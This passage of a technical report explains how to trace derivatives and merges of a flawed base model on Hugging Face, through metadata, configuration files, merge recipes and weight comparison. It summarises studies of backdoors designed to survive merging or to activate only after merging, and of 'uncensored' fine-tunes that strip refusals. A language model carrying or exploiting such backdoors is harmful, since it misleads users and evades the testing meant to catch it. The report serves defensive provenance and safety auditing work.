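The tree search can find a derivative only if its publisher declared a parent. Chen and colleagues checked by hand how often publishers do. They sampled 378 models from the 24,686 that make up the most-downloaded tenth of text-generation models on Hugging Face. Two reviewers independently judged each model's origins from developers' websites, GitHub repositories and their own knowledge of the field, and a third settled disagreements. The first two rarely disagreed: their Cohen's kappa was 0.921, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

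| Declaration in the metadata | Reviewers' conclusion | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A parent | Correct | 172 |
| A parent | Wrong | 5 |
| No parent | Derivative | 79 |
| No parent | Not a derivative | 122 |

The declarations therefore have a precision of 97.2% (172 of 177). By this count the sample had 172 + 79 = 251 derivatives, so recall is 68.5% (172 of 251). An investigator can trust almost every declared link, but nearly a third of the derivatives have none. A missing declaration is also weak evidence that a model is original, since 79 of the 201 models without a declared parent (39%) were derivatives.

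The 251 derivatives exclude the five models with wrong declarations, which may be derivatives too. Some of the five may declare the right parent but the wrong type of link, and a search that ignores link types would still find those. Depending on how many there are, recall for tracing is between 67% and 69%. Sampling error is larger, because with only 251 derivatives, the true recall for this group of models could be from about 63% to 74%.

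The reviewers' method probably overstates recall. They relied mainly on documentation, so they could have mistaken a derivative for an original model if its publisher never mentioned the parent.

### Why other models may differ

Popular models have many users, who may notice a missing parent and ask for it. Models with few downloads may have no documentation at all. The audit also excluded every model without a task label. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50.8% of 1.05 million models collected from Hugging Face had no task label. Those models averaged 168 downloads, compared with 2,168 for the rest.

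However, obscure models could have better metadata than popular ones, because some training libraries fill in the parent's name automatically. A hobbyist's adapter may have a complete record while a company's official release, uploaded by hand, does not. The audit did not cover image or speech models.

Scaling the audit up to the whole hub gives very different counts of undeclared derivatives depending on the ratio used. If recall were 68.5% everywhere, the 540,838 declared derivatives of June 2025 would imply about 240,000 undeclared ones. If 39% of all models without a declared parent were derivatives, there would be about 500,000. Neither figure is reliable enough to use as an estimate.

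### How missing links add up

A search that starts at the flawed base reaches a distant descendant only if the metadata records every link between them. If publishers declare each link independently with probability 0.685, a chain of four links is complete with probability 0.685⁴, or about 22%. For six links, the average length of the chains that Chen and colleagues traced, the probability is about 10%.

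The share of a whole family that the search finds also falls. If a base model has ten children, each with ten children of its own, the search would find on average 6.85 of the children and 46.9 of the 100 grandchildren, together 49% of the 110 descendants.

Real families don't follow this model, because the links are not independent and some matter far more than others. Many publishers name the original base instead of the model they started from. This helps if the flaw is in the original base, because the search finds those derivatives in one step even when the intermediate links are missing, but it hides derivatives if the flaw began in an intermediate fine-tune, because their metadata doesn't point to that fine-tune. A merge may also remain reachable through one parent when its link to another is missing.

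A single missing link can also hide a whole branch. The search reaches most of the Granite 3.1 tree through two fine-tunes. If their publishers had left out the parent, the search would have returned 16 models instead of 146. A missing link to one of the quantized copies would have removed only that copy from the results.

Even an important model can lack a declared link to its base. Chen and colleagues found that the metadata for Google's gemma-2b-it, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2B, did not link it to Gemma-2B. A search from Gemma-2B would therefore have missed gemma-2b-it, along with any model whose only declared connection to Gemma-2B was through it. Before running the search, an investigator should look up the flawed model's official variants by hand and add them to the search queue.

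### Why links are missing

Chen and colleagues give two reasons why models lack a declared parent. Developers forget to fill in the field, as apparently happened with gemma-2b-it, and Hugging Face has no link type for format conversion, pruning or distillation. Their example of the second is the search company Qdrant's quantized copy of the text-embedding model bge-small-en-v1.5, which is in the ONNX file format and has no declared parent. But the missing link type only partly explains the omission, since Qdrant could have named the parent and left the type blank. More link types would mainly make the labels more accurate.

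Some publishers may leave the parent out on purpose. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, point out that fine-tuning may violate the original model's license, which gives a publisher a reason to hide the parent. Nobody knows how common this is. Chen and colleagues do not list it as a cause, but the reviewers looked on GitHub, where a publisher who wanted to hide a parent would be unlikely to describe it.

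Many publishers evidently disclose a model's parent even when the licenses conflict. Ajibode and colleagues found that 34.8% of the license patterns along visible lineages were incompatible, most often because a model with a non-commercial license had a descendant whose license allowed commercial use. But publishers who successfully hid the parent would not appear in this data, so it can't be used to estimate how many publishers hide one.

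Deleting a model breaks links that publishers did declare, so these losses add to the ones in the audit. In an average week of the study by Chen and colleagues, the deletion of 127 parent models made 528 other models untraceable. These were spread over 78 clusters, about seven in each. At that rate, more than 27,000 models would become untraceable in a year.

If the flawed base itself has disappeared, its direct children still have its name in their metadata, so the search can start from that name. If a fine-tune further down has disappeared, the investigator needs an older snapshot to link the models below it back to the base. Deleting a base also stops its adapters from working, except for people with a saved copy or a mirror of the base.

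### The picture in 2024

Horwitz and colleagues analyzed the model cards of more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face. About 290,000 models (36%) had no card. Using Meta's language model Llama 3, the researchers classified 35% of the remaining cards as having no useful information about the model's origins. Overall, about 60% of the models had no card or an uninformative one.

Horwitz and colleagues read 500 randomly chosen cards and estimated that fewer than half of the roughly 330,000 models with informative cards had their actual parent listed. Many of the informative cards mentioned only the original base. At most about 165,000 models, or a fifth of the total, therefore had a card that listed their actual parent.

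This does not mean that recall was 20% in 2024, because the total includes original models, which have no parent to declare. Chen and colleagues calculated recall only for derivatives. The share of all models with a declared parent is a fairer comparison over time, and it was 29.8% in the June 2025 data. In February 2026, Wei and colleagues found derivation links for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, or 29.4%, before they removed links of uncertain type. They also searched more metadata fields than Chen and colleagues did. The hub had grown by about 740,000 models, with no sign that publishers were declaring parents more often.

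### Recovering parents from other text

The parent's name is often public but missing from the field that Hugging Face uses to build the tree. The reviewers in the audit found 79 such derivatives. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) paid trained annotators to record the origins of 2,875 heavily downloaded models because the hub's metadata often lacked them. These models account for 49.6% of all downloads, so an investigator may be able to look up the parent of a popular derivative in those records. For the rest, programs have to search the text in each repository.

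The configuration file of a Transformers model often has a "_name_or_path" field, which can show where the developer loaded the starting weights from. For example, the field contains "microsoft/DialoGPT-small" for a small chatbot called rockchatbot. Ajibode and colleagues read this field for 317,133 language models. When it was missing or incomplete, they used the "base_model" field on the model card. They obtained some text for 93.46% of the models.

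Much of that text was useless because it pointed to a temporary folder or a location on the developer's own computer. Ajibode and colleagues discarded everything that did not match a public model in their data, which left 150,951 parent–child pairs, so only about half of the entries led to a parent. Some of these pairs were already declared on the model card, so the total overstates the number of newly recovered links. Where both sources named a parent, the researchers saw no disagreements.

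A configuration can still point to a model whose weights were never used, because a developer who trains a new model from scratch may start by copying another model's configuration, including the old path. The base name in an adapter's configuration is more reliable, because an adapter with the wrong name will fail or run on the wrong weights.

**Repository names.** A repository's name can identify the parent model when the configuration gives only a local path. For example, the company Pruna AI published a compressed model whose configuration points to a cache folder on a server. Its repository is called "mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2-bnb-4bit-smashed", which gives the parent's publisher, name and version, as well as the quantization method.

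Developers usually add each new modification to the end of a model's name, so an investigator can trace the changes from newest to oldest by reading the name from right to left. "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-bnb-4bit" is a 4-bit copy of a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. A program that searched names for "DeepSeek-R1" would wrongly list it as derived from R1's weights. Names are also easy to change, so they don't help identify the parent when a publisher wants to hide it.

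Model cards often describe training in ordinary sentences, but they also mention other models for comparison, so Ajibode and colleagues excluded this prose. Searching for phrases such as "fine-tuned from", or having a language model read the whole card, can distinguish base models from comparisons better than searching for names alone. When the flaw is dangerous, even a noisy method is worth using, because a wrong match adds just one more test. The investigator should record which sentence produced each link so that others can check it.

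**Tokenizer files.** If a model has no useful text, its tokenizer can still narrow the search. The investigator compares the tokenizer file's hash with that of the flawed base, then compares the vocabulary and special tokens if the hashes differ. Unusual tokens that the base's developer added are better evidence than a standard vocabulary. But unrelated models can use the same tokenizer, as StableLM and Pythia do, and a derivative's developer can add tokens or replace the file. A match makes a model a candidate for weight comparison but does not prove that it derives from the flawed base.

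### What metadata imputation can add

Ajibode and colleagues built SemFin, a tool that imputes five metadata fields, meaning it predicts their missing values from the information available. It represents each model by its repository tags and the names, but not the values, of the settings in its configuration file. A set of decision trees trained on models with known metadata then predicts the missing field. For instance, a setting called "quantization_config.bits" suggests that the model is a quantization.

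SemFin predicted how a model was derived, such as by fine-tuning or merging, with 83.2% accuracy on 16,579 models held out from training. The better of two methods that copy labels from related models reached 68.0% on the models for which it gave an answer. SemFin's accuracy was 97.7% for the architecture, 94.5% for the software library, 91.3% for the task and 74.2% for the license.

The 83.2% score should be read with caution. Ajibode and colleagues assigned each model's correct method by searching configurations, tags and names for keywords such as "lora" and "4bit", rather than by hand, so the score partly measures how well SemFin reproduces those rules. They removed exact matches with the answers from SemFin's input, but closely related clues remained. The test also used only models for which all five fields were known, and models with missing metadata may be harder to classify. SemFin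 was weaker on rare methods. In cross-validation on the training data, its accuracy averaged 66.7% when all eight methods counted equally, though giving rare methods more weight in training raised this to 82.3%.

SemFin's larger limitation for tracing a flaw is that it does not predict a model's parent. Ajibode and colleagues used it to label links they already had, which raised the number of chains with a known method from 31,795 to 131,788. These labels could help an investigator decide what to test first, for example by separating probable quantizations, which tend to stay close to the base, from fine-tunes. But if a model's metadata, configuration, repository name and card contain no usable parent name, SemFin will not supply one.

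## Tracing merged models that have several parents

Most derivatives have one parent, so an investigator who finds it can stop looking. A merge has at least two, so it can still have a flawed parent after the investigator finds a clean one. How much of a flawed parent remains in the merge depends on how the developer combined the weights.

### How developers merge models

The simplest merge is a weighted average. If W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the same weight matrix in three parents, the merged matrix is

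W = λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂ + λ₃W₃,

where the coefficients λ add up to 1. The parents are usually fine-tunes of one base model, because averaging unrelated networks rarely gives a usable result. Each parent's matrix is then B + Δᵢ, where B is the base's matrix and Δᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a technical report on finance and Thai language models, rewrites the average as a change to the base:

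W = B + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + λ₃Δ₃.

The merged model contains all of the shared base B but only a fraction of each parent's fine-tuning. A flaw in B therefore carries over at full strength, while a flaw introduced by fine-tuning the first parent is scaled by λ₁, that parent's merge weight.

Task arithmetic uses the second formula without requiring the coefficients to add up to 1. A developer can add two fine-tuning differences, each with a coefficient of 1, so neither is diluted.

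Two common variants, TIES and DARE, remove some of each parent's changes before combining them. TIES drops the smallest changes, then compares the parents at each weight and keeps only the changes in the prevailing direction. A flaw may not survive TIES if it relies on many small changes or if the other parents move the same weights in the opposite direction. DARE deletes changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. At a density of 0.6, it keeps about 60% of the changes and divides them by 0.6, so the expected total stays the same.

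Spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, combines two parents along an arc instead of a straight line. If the angle between their weights is Ω, the result at position t is

W = [sin((1 − t)Ω) W₁ + sin(tΩ) W₂] / sin Ω.

In practice, slerp is almost the same as averaging. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for checking a model's ancestry, reports that the parents of merges typically have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. At 0.99, a halfway slerp gives each parent a coefficient of 0.501 instead of 0.5.

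Layer stacking copies whole layers. For example, a developer could take layers 1 to 24 of one 32-layer model and layers 9 to 32 of another to make a 48-layer model. The copied layers keep their parent's exact weights, but a flaw that depends on an omitted layer may disappear.

Developers can also join models as experts. They place the parents' feed-forward blocks side by side in each layer and add a router, a small network that decides how much each block contributes for a given token. The output is

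y = g₁(x)E₁(x) + g₂(x)E₂(x) + …,

where E₁ and E₂ are the parents' blocks and g₁ and g₂ are the router's scores. The other parts of the layer, such as attention, usually come from one model. The flawed parent's blocks remain intact but affect the output only when the router selects them, so a test with the wrong prompts could miss the flaw.

### Calculating a parent's share from the recipe

Many developers merge models with mergekit, an open-source toolkit that reads the method, parents and coefficients from a configuration file. Some publish this file on the model card, and an investigator can use it to calculate the flawed parent's share of the merge. For example, if the file specifies a weighted average of three parents with weights of 2, 1 and 1, dividing each weight by the total gives shares of 50%, 25% and 25%.

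Monarch-7B is a merge of three Mistral fine-tunes, made using DARE and TIES with coefficients of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If the second parent's fine-tuning had introduced a flaw, the merge would contain roughly 34% of the change that caused it.

A single percentage for each parent's share can mislead when the merge recipe varies by layer. In NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, the first layer's attention weights come entirely from one parent and the last layer's entirely from the other. For the feed-forward weights, the parents are swapped. The merge is about 64% one parent and 36% the other overall, but a flaw in the first layer's attention weights would be inherited either fully or not at all, depending on which parent had it.

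If developers use a merged model as a parent in another merge, the shares multiply. A fine-tune that makes up 34% of the first merge makes up 17% of a second merge in which the first has half the weight.

### Why the family tree becomes a graph

Laufer and colleagues note that a model family without merges is a tree, in which every model has at most one parent. Merges turn it into a directed acyclic graph, in which a model can have several parents but following the links never leads back to the same model.

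A flaw can reach the same model by more than one path. Suppose a flawed fine-tune F makes up half of a merge M, and another developer then averages M equally with F. The new model gets 25% of its fine-tuning from F through M and another 50% directly, or 75% in total. The investigator can calculate any ancestor's share by multiplying the coefficients along each path and adding the results. This works only if all the merges are averages of models with the same base, and it ignores any training between merges.

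Simplifying the graph into a tree can hide the flawed parent. Ajibode and colleagues kept only the most-downloaded parent of each merge, because including every parent would have counted the same merge several times. This suited their comparison of how developers reuse models, but a search for affected models that used the same method would miss every merge whose flawed parent was not the most downloaded.

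### How several parents change the risk

Each extra parent is another possible source of flaws. If each of three parents independently has a 10% chance of carrying a flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. For ten parents, it is 65.1%.

But parents that share a base are not independent. If the whole 10% risk comes from the base, either all three parents have the flaw or none does, and the merge's risk is still 10%. If the base has a 5% chance of a flaw and fine-tuning raises each parent's total to 10%, the merge's risk is 19.2%.

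Merging spreads a flaw that arose in a fine-tune more than one in the common base, because it can carry the fine-tune's flaw into models whose other ancestors were all free of it. A flaw in the base has already reached all the parents, and a search from the base would find the merged model through any of them.

### How common merges are

Merges are only 2.4% of declared derivatives, but merging was the most common operation in 48.5% of the chains that Chen and colleagues traced. Fine-tuning was the most common in 45.4% and quantization in 6.1%. An operation can be the most common in a chain without making up most of its links, so fewer than 48.5% of the chains may consist mostly of merges.

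Merges inflate the average chain length by multiplying the number of paths, and they probably inflate the 48.5% in the same way. Suppose two developers each merge the same two fine-tunes, then each merge the two results, and so on. After five rounds they have made only ten merges, but 64 chains lead from the original fine-tunes to the last two models. The 48.5% is therefore a poor guide to how many models have a merge in their ancestry.

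The number of merges to expect depends on the flawed base model. Merging makes up 18.5% of the operations in Mistral-7B's cluster and 12.8% in Llama-3-8B's, but only 1.7% in the cluster of the image generator FLUX.1-dev and 0.01% in DistilBERT's. Of the merged models labelled with a task, 94% are language models.

Some merges combine so many models that any one parent's share must be small. The merge with 65 declared parents would contain about 1.5% of each parent's fine-tuning if all had equal weight. Repeated merging can dilute a parent even more. One chain of 23 successive merges starts from recoilme-gemma-2-9B-v0.2, a Gemma 2 model. If each merge gave half the weight to the model before it, the chain would pass on about one eight-millionth of what distinguishes the first model from Gemma 2, although the final model could inherit more through other paths.

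### Whether flaws survive merging

A parent's share of the weights does not reliably predict how strongly its flaw will show in the merged model. Chen and colleagues tested popular merges and their parents for hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection (hostile instructions in the text a model is processing). The merges seldom scored near their parents' average and tended to match either the safest or the riskiest parent. One merge had almost the same hallucination rate as its worst parent, while two others had rates close to their best parent's.

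The paper reports eight merges but lists only seven, five of them from the Qwen2.5 family, and doesn't define how close a merge must be to a parent to count as a match. Its formula for the hallucination rate also counts faithful summaries, although the paper treats a higher rate as worse. The results are a good reason to test every merge, but there are too few of them to predict which parent a merge will resemble.

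Ancestry is more useful for predicting general ability. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) used up to 2,934 models and their family links, including merges, to predict benchmark scores. Adding the links raised the correlation between predicted and real scores by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. Their simplest method averages the scores of a model's relatives. Such averages can't reliably rule out a backdoor, because a backdoor can disappear in one merge and survive at full strength in another.

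In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that merging can remove a backdoor or leave it working. They merged three fine-tunes of Llama-3-8B, one of which they had trained to give a fixed answer whenever a trigger word appeared. An ordinary backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs before merging and on none afterwards, with all four merge methods they tried. A backdoor designed to survive merging still worked on 91.8% to 100% of triggered inputs afterwards.

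The designed backdoor stayed 100% effective as the researchers increased the number of merged models from two to six. It also remained effective when the flawed parent's coefficient was only 0.2, but weakened at lower values. It survived merging with publicly available models, including a mathematics model from Nvidia.

*BadJudge* (2025), a study of backdoors in models that grade other models' answers, treats merging as a defense because a coefficient of 0.5 can dilute the backdoor. The ordinary backdoor in *Merge Hijacking* supports this. But a low coefficient is weak evidence that a merge is safe if an attacker expected people to merge the model.

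Testing the parents can also miss a backdoor. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes models whose backdoor never worked before merging but worked on about 86% to 96% of triggered requests afterwards. When a merge has a backdoor, one of its parents may therefore be the source even if they all test clean. The investigator should then test other merges made from the same parents. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also recommends adversarial tests of the merged model because combining weights can create new vulnerabilities.

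**Lost safety training.** The effect of a parent without safety training depends more predictably on its coefficient. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merges from three base models, using four methods and five coefficients. Each merge added either a mathematics fine-tune or an "uncensored" one, whose developer had removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They gave every merge 400 harmful requests and counted a response as harmful only if two automated judges agreed.

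Qwen2.5-7B alone complied with 20% of the requests. Compliance rose with the uncensored fine-tune's coefficient, reaching 61%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 17% to 54%. Results from the four merging methods differed by no more than 3.5 percentage points. However, each merge combined a base with just one fine-tune, and at a coefficient of 1, task arithmetic reproduces that fine-tune. The experiment shows how the harm grows with a flawed parent's share, but a safe second parent might change the result.

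The mathematics fine-tune seemed to make Qwen and Llama slightly safer, although Ma and colleagues attribute most of the apparent improvement to errors in judging copyright requests. Mistral-7B had weaker safety training and complied with 48% of the requests before merging. Both fine-tunes raised this to between 51% and 65%.

Ma and colleagues then used an automated attack that searches for text that gets past a model's refusals. Compliance rose from 10–24% to 28–38% in the Qwen mathematics merges but barely changed in the Llama ones. Under the same attack, compliance in the unmerged Qwen model rose from 24% to 48%, so the merges probably inherited this weakness from the base. The averaging formula implies the same, since a merge keeps all of the base that its parents share.

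*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports a similar pattern in all ten pairwise merges of five safety-trained models. The merged models complied with almost no harmful requests when they weren't under attack, but they still inherited weaknesses from their shared pretrained model.

Merging can also weaken a parent model's fix for a flaw in its base. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models in different proportions. Safety scores on a toxicity test fell toward the base models' scores of about 43% to 60%, while scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed.

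The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base alone. This is plausible for toxicity, where the merge lies between a safer model and a less safe one, but it doesn't hold for all merges, because backdoors that activate on merging can make a merge more dangerous than any of its parents.

### Recovering the parents of an undocumented merge

If a publisher provides no recipe, an investigator may be able to work it out from the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes small samples of weights from the same positions in every model. In an averaged merge, the sampled weights combine in the same proportions as the full matrices, so the tool can search for the coefficients that best reproduce the merge. It fits the differences from the shared base:

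W − B ≈ β₁(W₁ − B) + β₂(W₂ − B) + …

The base's share is 1 minus the sum of the β coefficients. Subtracting the base's weights makes the parents' contributions easier to separate. The parents' full weights are so similar that many combinations of them would fit almost equally well, but the differences produced by separate fine-tuning runs usually have little in common.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on three models with known histories. For Monarch-7B, it estimated coefficients of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, all within 0.011 of the published values. For NeuralPipe, the estimated shares for the attention weights had a correlation of 0.999 with the published layer-by-layer curve. The third model, AlphaMonarch-7B, is a direct descendant of Monarch-7B, and the method correctly estimated a coefficient of 1.000 for Monarch and about 0 for two decoys.

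The tool nevertheless labelled Monarch-7B "ambiguous". It labels a model a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent, and Monarch's mixture removed 21.9%. Two of Monarch's parents had nearly identical fine-tuning differences, and DARE's random deletions added noise. Lowering the threshold enough to include Monarch would create false positives, because adding an irrelevant second parent to an ordinary fine-tune can remove about 25% of the error by chance. An investigator should therefore check the coefficients as well as the label.

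The method also needs a list of candidate parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left Monarch off the list for AlphaMonarch, the tool gave one of AlphaMonarch's grandparents a coefficient of 0.44. That coefficient reflected shared ancestry, not the merge recipe. When tracing a flaw, the list should include the flawed model, its base and other popular fine-tunes of that base. If its coefficient is close to zero and the other candidates reproduce the merge well, the flawed model probably was not a major parent.

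Small contributions are harder to rule out, because a 1.5% share in a merge of 65 models is not much larger than the error for Monarch. The evidence also comes from only three models in a preprint by two independent researchers, which is too little to estimate how often the method would miss a parent.

The tool rejects merges with a changed number of layers, but merges that stack layers can be easier to trace than those that average weights. An investigator can compare every layer of the merge with every layer of the flawed model, and copied layers will match exactly unless the developer trained them further or changed their precision. The same comparison works for the feed-forward blocks of models joined as experts. For example, Chen and colleagues count three parents for Beyonder-4x7B-v3 in their supply-chain study, although its name suggests four experts. Either one parent supplied two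 of the experts or a parent is missing from the list, and comparing the blocks could show which.

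## Finding undeclared descendants by comparing weights

If a model's metadata, configuration and name don't identify its parent, its weights may show where it came from. A derivative's weights usually stay measurably close to its parent's, while separately trained models have unrelated weights even if they share an architecture. The comparison requires both models' weights, so an investigator has to request access to any gated repositories first. Adapters uploaded alone contain no base weights, so this method doesn't cover them.

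### Searching in stages

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so downloading 10,000 candidates would mean transferring 140 terabytes. An investigator can avoid most of this by working in stages:

1. **Screen by architecture.** Read each candidate's configuration file, which takes up a few kilobytes, and compare its settings with those of the flawed model. The most useful setting is the hidden size, the number of values the model uses to represent each token internally.
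2. **Compare a few cheap tensors.** A safetensors file begins with an index, so a program can download only the tensors it needs. With a hidden size of 4,096, a normalization vector takes up 8 kilobytes and a query matrix (part of the attention layer) 34 megabytes. Three query matrices from different depths come to about 100 megabytes per candidate, or one terabyte for all 10,000.
3. **Compare fully.** Download the remaining weights only for candidates that match or give an unclear result.

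The architecture screen should be used to choose which candidates to compare first, not to discard any, because a descendant's architecture can differ from its base model's. Pruning can reduce the number of layers or the hidden size, and a developer can convert an ordinary model into a mixture of experts.

A descendant's layers can also be in different positions from the base model's. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compared every layer of SOLAR-10.7B with every layer of Mistral-7B and found that SOLAR consists of Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24. A program that compared only layers with the same number would have missed half the matches.

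### Cosine similarity

The basic measure for two matrices of the same shape is cosine similarity. Writing out the matrices as two lists of n numbers, a and b, it is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a. Identical matrices score 1, and matrices with no linear relationship score about 0.

The cosine between independently trained weights is near zero because the products aᵢbᵢ are about as likely to be negative as positive, so they mostly cancel out. For two matrices of n random entries that average zero, the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√n. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, so the standard deviation is 1/4,096, or about 0.0002.

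Fine-tuning barely lowers the cosine similarity between the parent's weights and the child's. If training adds a change that is r times the size of the original weights and unrelated to their direction, the cosine is 1/√(1 + r²). For r = 0.1, that is 0.995.

Zhang and Goldstein's tests with random noise match this formula. When they added noise as large as the weights to the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) of Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the cosine fell to 0.707, but the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 50.4% to 27.1%, close to guessing. Even noise three times as large left a cosine of 0.316, more than a thousand times the typical value for unrelated matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. Random noise therefore makes a model useless long before it hides its origin, but trillions of tokens of further training can move the weights much further and leave the model working.

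Unrelated weights have a cosine near zero only when their values average about zero. Normalization weights usually start at 1 and stay mostly positive. If two unrelated vectors have entries that average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, their cosine is about 0.92. A high score on these small vectors is therefore weak evidence of descent, though a low score is still informative.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

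Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* is an open-source program that automates a staged comparison. It can compare two models directly or scan one model against a database of about 150 base models. After checking the configurations, it calculates five signals from the weights:

| Signal | What the kit compares | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How similar selected tokens' embeddings are to one another | Needs comparable tokens in both models |
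| Embedding norm distribution | The spread of embedding lengths | Models trained on similar text may have similar spreads |
| Norm layer fingerprint | Weights of the normalization layers | Unrelated models can score high |
| Layer energy profile | The overall size of the weights in each layer | Removing layers changes the profile |
| WVC | Weight values or per-layer statistics, depending on the description | Statistics are less distinctive than the weights themselves |

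For the anchor signal, the kit picks tokens from several scripts and calculates the cosine similarity between each pair of their embeddings within each model. It then correlates the two models' grids of similarities. Reordering the embedding columns doesn't change a grid, because the products in a cosine can be added in any order.

In Cisco's announcement, WVC stands for "Weight-Value Cosine", a direct comparison of weights whose result should be essentially zero for independent models. In the documentation for version 1.0.0, it stands for "Weight Vector Correlation", a comparison of each layer's statistical signature. Only the direct comparison has the near-zero baseline, so an investigator who relies on WVC should check which one the installed version calculates.

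The kit combines the signals into an identity score by taking their weighted average. If it cannot calculate a signal, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, it leaves that signal out and gives the others more weight. The score for a heavily modified model may therefore depend on only a few signals.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, using a threshold of 0.70. The kit classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly, including all the ordinary fine-tunes and quantizations and all the unrelated models that shared a tokenizer.

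All four errors were related pairs that the kit missed, and all involved extreme restructuring. Cisco's examples are a 12-layer model distilled into four layers with half the hidden size, and continued pretraining with a completely rebuilt vocabulary. The kit found 51 of the 55 related pairs, a recall of 93%, and had no false positives. But with only 56 unrelated pairs tested, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 5%, which would produce many false matches in a search of the whole hub.

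The results are probably optimistic. Cisco was testing its own tool and, according to the documentation, set the weights of the five signals using a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one it used for the test. A tool tuned on its test pairs usually does worse on new ones.

The scan mode also has limits for tracing a flaw. Its database may not include the flawed model, especially if that model is a fine-tune. If it doesn't, the investigator has to compare each candidate with the flawed model directly. A scan considers only reference models in the same size group as the candidate or an adjacent one. The groups are up to 1 billion parameters, 1 to 10 billion, 10 to 40 billion, and above 40 billion. A scan would therefore never compare a 3-billion-parameter model with the 70-billion-parameter base it was pruned from.

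### Does an identical architecture show descent?

Cisco claims in its announcement that two models with identical architecture specifications "can be confidently classified as related". The kit follows this rule and reports a "Confirmed Match" if the configurations match exactly, or if they belong to the same family and have matching dimensions, regardless of the weight signals.

This conflicts with Cisco's own definition of provenance, which counts models that share only an architecture as independent. According to the announcement, a configuration file cannot show whether a developer copied the weights or trained new ones.

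An experiment by Zhang and Goldstein shows why the rule fails. They trained four small models with the same architecture, using two random starting points and two datasets. Models from different starting points had no significant similarity in their embeddings, even when trained on the same data. Yet the kit's documented rule would classify any two of the four as a confirmed match.

Cisco reports that the kit correctly separated OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of Meta's Llama, from Llama-2. Under the documented rule, the kit could do this only if the two models' configurations differed enough for it to compare their weights. The shortcut therefore wrongly confirms a match when independent developers copy all of another model's settings, but not when they choose different ones. An investigator should use the identity score even when the kit reports a confirmed match.

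In the same experiment, models from the same random starting point matched, although neither was trained from the other. Zhang and Goldstein deliberately count such models as related. But for someone tracing a flaw that arose in training, the match would be a false positive, because the shared starting point existed before the flaw.

### How AWM undoes reordering

A simple cosine comparison fails if someone has changed the order of a model's hidden dimensions. Suppose a model represents each token with three numbers, (a, b, c). If a developer stored them as (c, a, b) and made the matching change in every layer, the model would give the same output. But a program comparing the two versions position by position would compare a with c and find little similarity.

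In *AWM* (2025; ICLR 2026), Zeng, Chen and colleagues describe a way to recover the original order. They show that with RMSNorm, the normalization step in many current language models, generally only three such changes to the embeddings leave the output unaffected: reordering the dimensions, flipping their signs and multiplying everything by one constant.

AWM uses the tokens as reference points. A common word has its own row in both models' embedding matrices, whatever the order of the columns. The method has five steps:

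1. Keep only the embedding rows for tokens that occur in both vocabularies.
2. Calculate the cosine between every column of one matrix and every column of the other.
3. Pair the columns one to one so that the sum of the cosines, ignoring their signs, is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every combination.
4. Apply the pairing to the first model's query and key matrices in every layer, flipping the sign of any column whose cosine was negative.
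5. Compare the aligned matrices and average the results over all layers.

For example, if a column in one model has cosine similarities of 0.02, −0.97 and 0.01 with three columns in the other, AWM would pair it with the second column and flip its sign.

This aligns the columns of the query and key matrices, but someone may also have reordered or rotated their rows. AWM deals with this in step 5 by using centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be an aligned matrix, turned so that each row belongs to one hidden dimension. CKA calculates K = XXᵀ, a table of the products between every two rows. A rotation U leaves the table unchanged:

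(XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

Reordering is a special case in which U only rearranges positions. After centering the two models' tables, CKA calculates their cosine similarity:

CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖).

Ordinary CKA is biased when it uses a limited number of rows, so AWM uses a corrected version. For models with continued pretraining, the average separation from unrelated pairs was 11 standard deviations without the correction and 218 with it.

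If the models have different numbers of layers, AWM compares every layer of one with every layer of the other, then pairs the layers the same way it pairs the columns. The calculation takes less than 30 seconds on one Nvidia 3090 graphics card. AWM needs only the embeddings and the query and key matrices, which make up about 2.4 of the 13.5 gigabytes in Llama-2-7B.

### How well AWM finds modified models

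Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 derivatives and 90 unrelated pairs. Every derivative had a higher similarity score than every unrelated pair. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 1.5%, while eight derivatives of Llama-2-7B scored between 96.8% and 99.99%.

They reported the harder cases as the number of standard deviations above the average unrelated pair. One standard deviation works out at about 0.28 percentage points, so it is possible to convert these scores back to approximate similarities:

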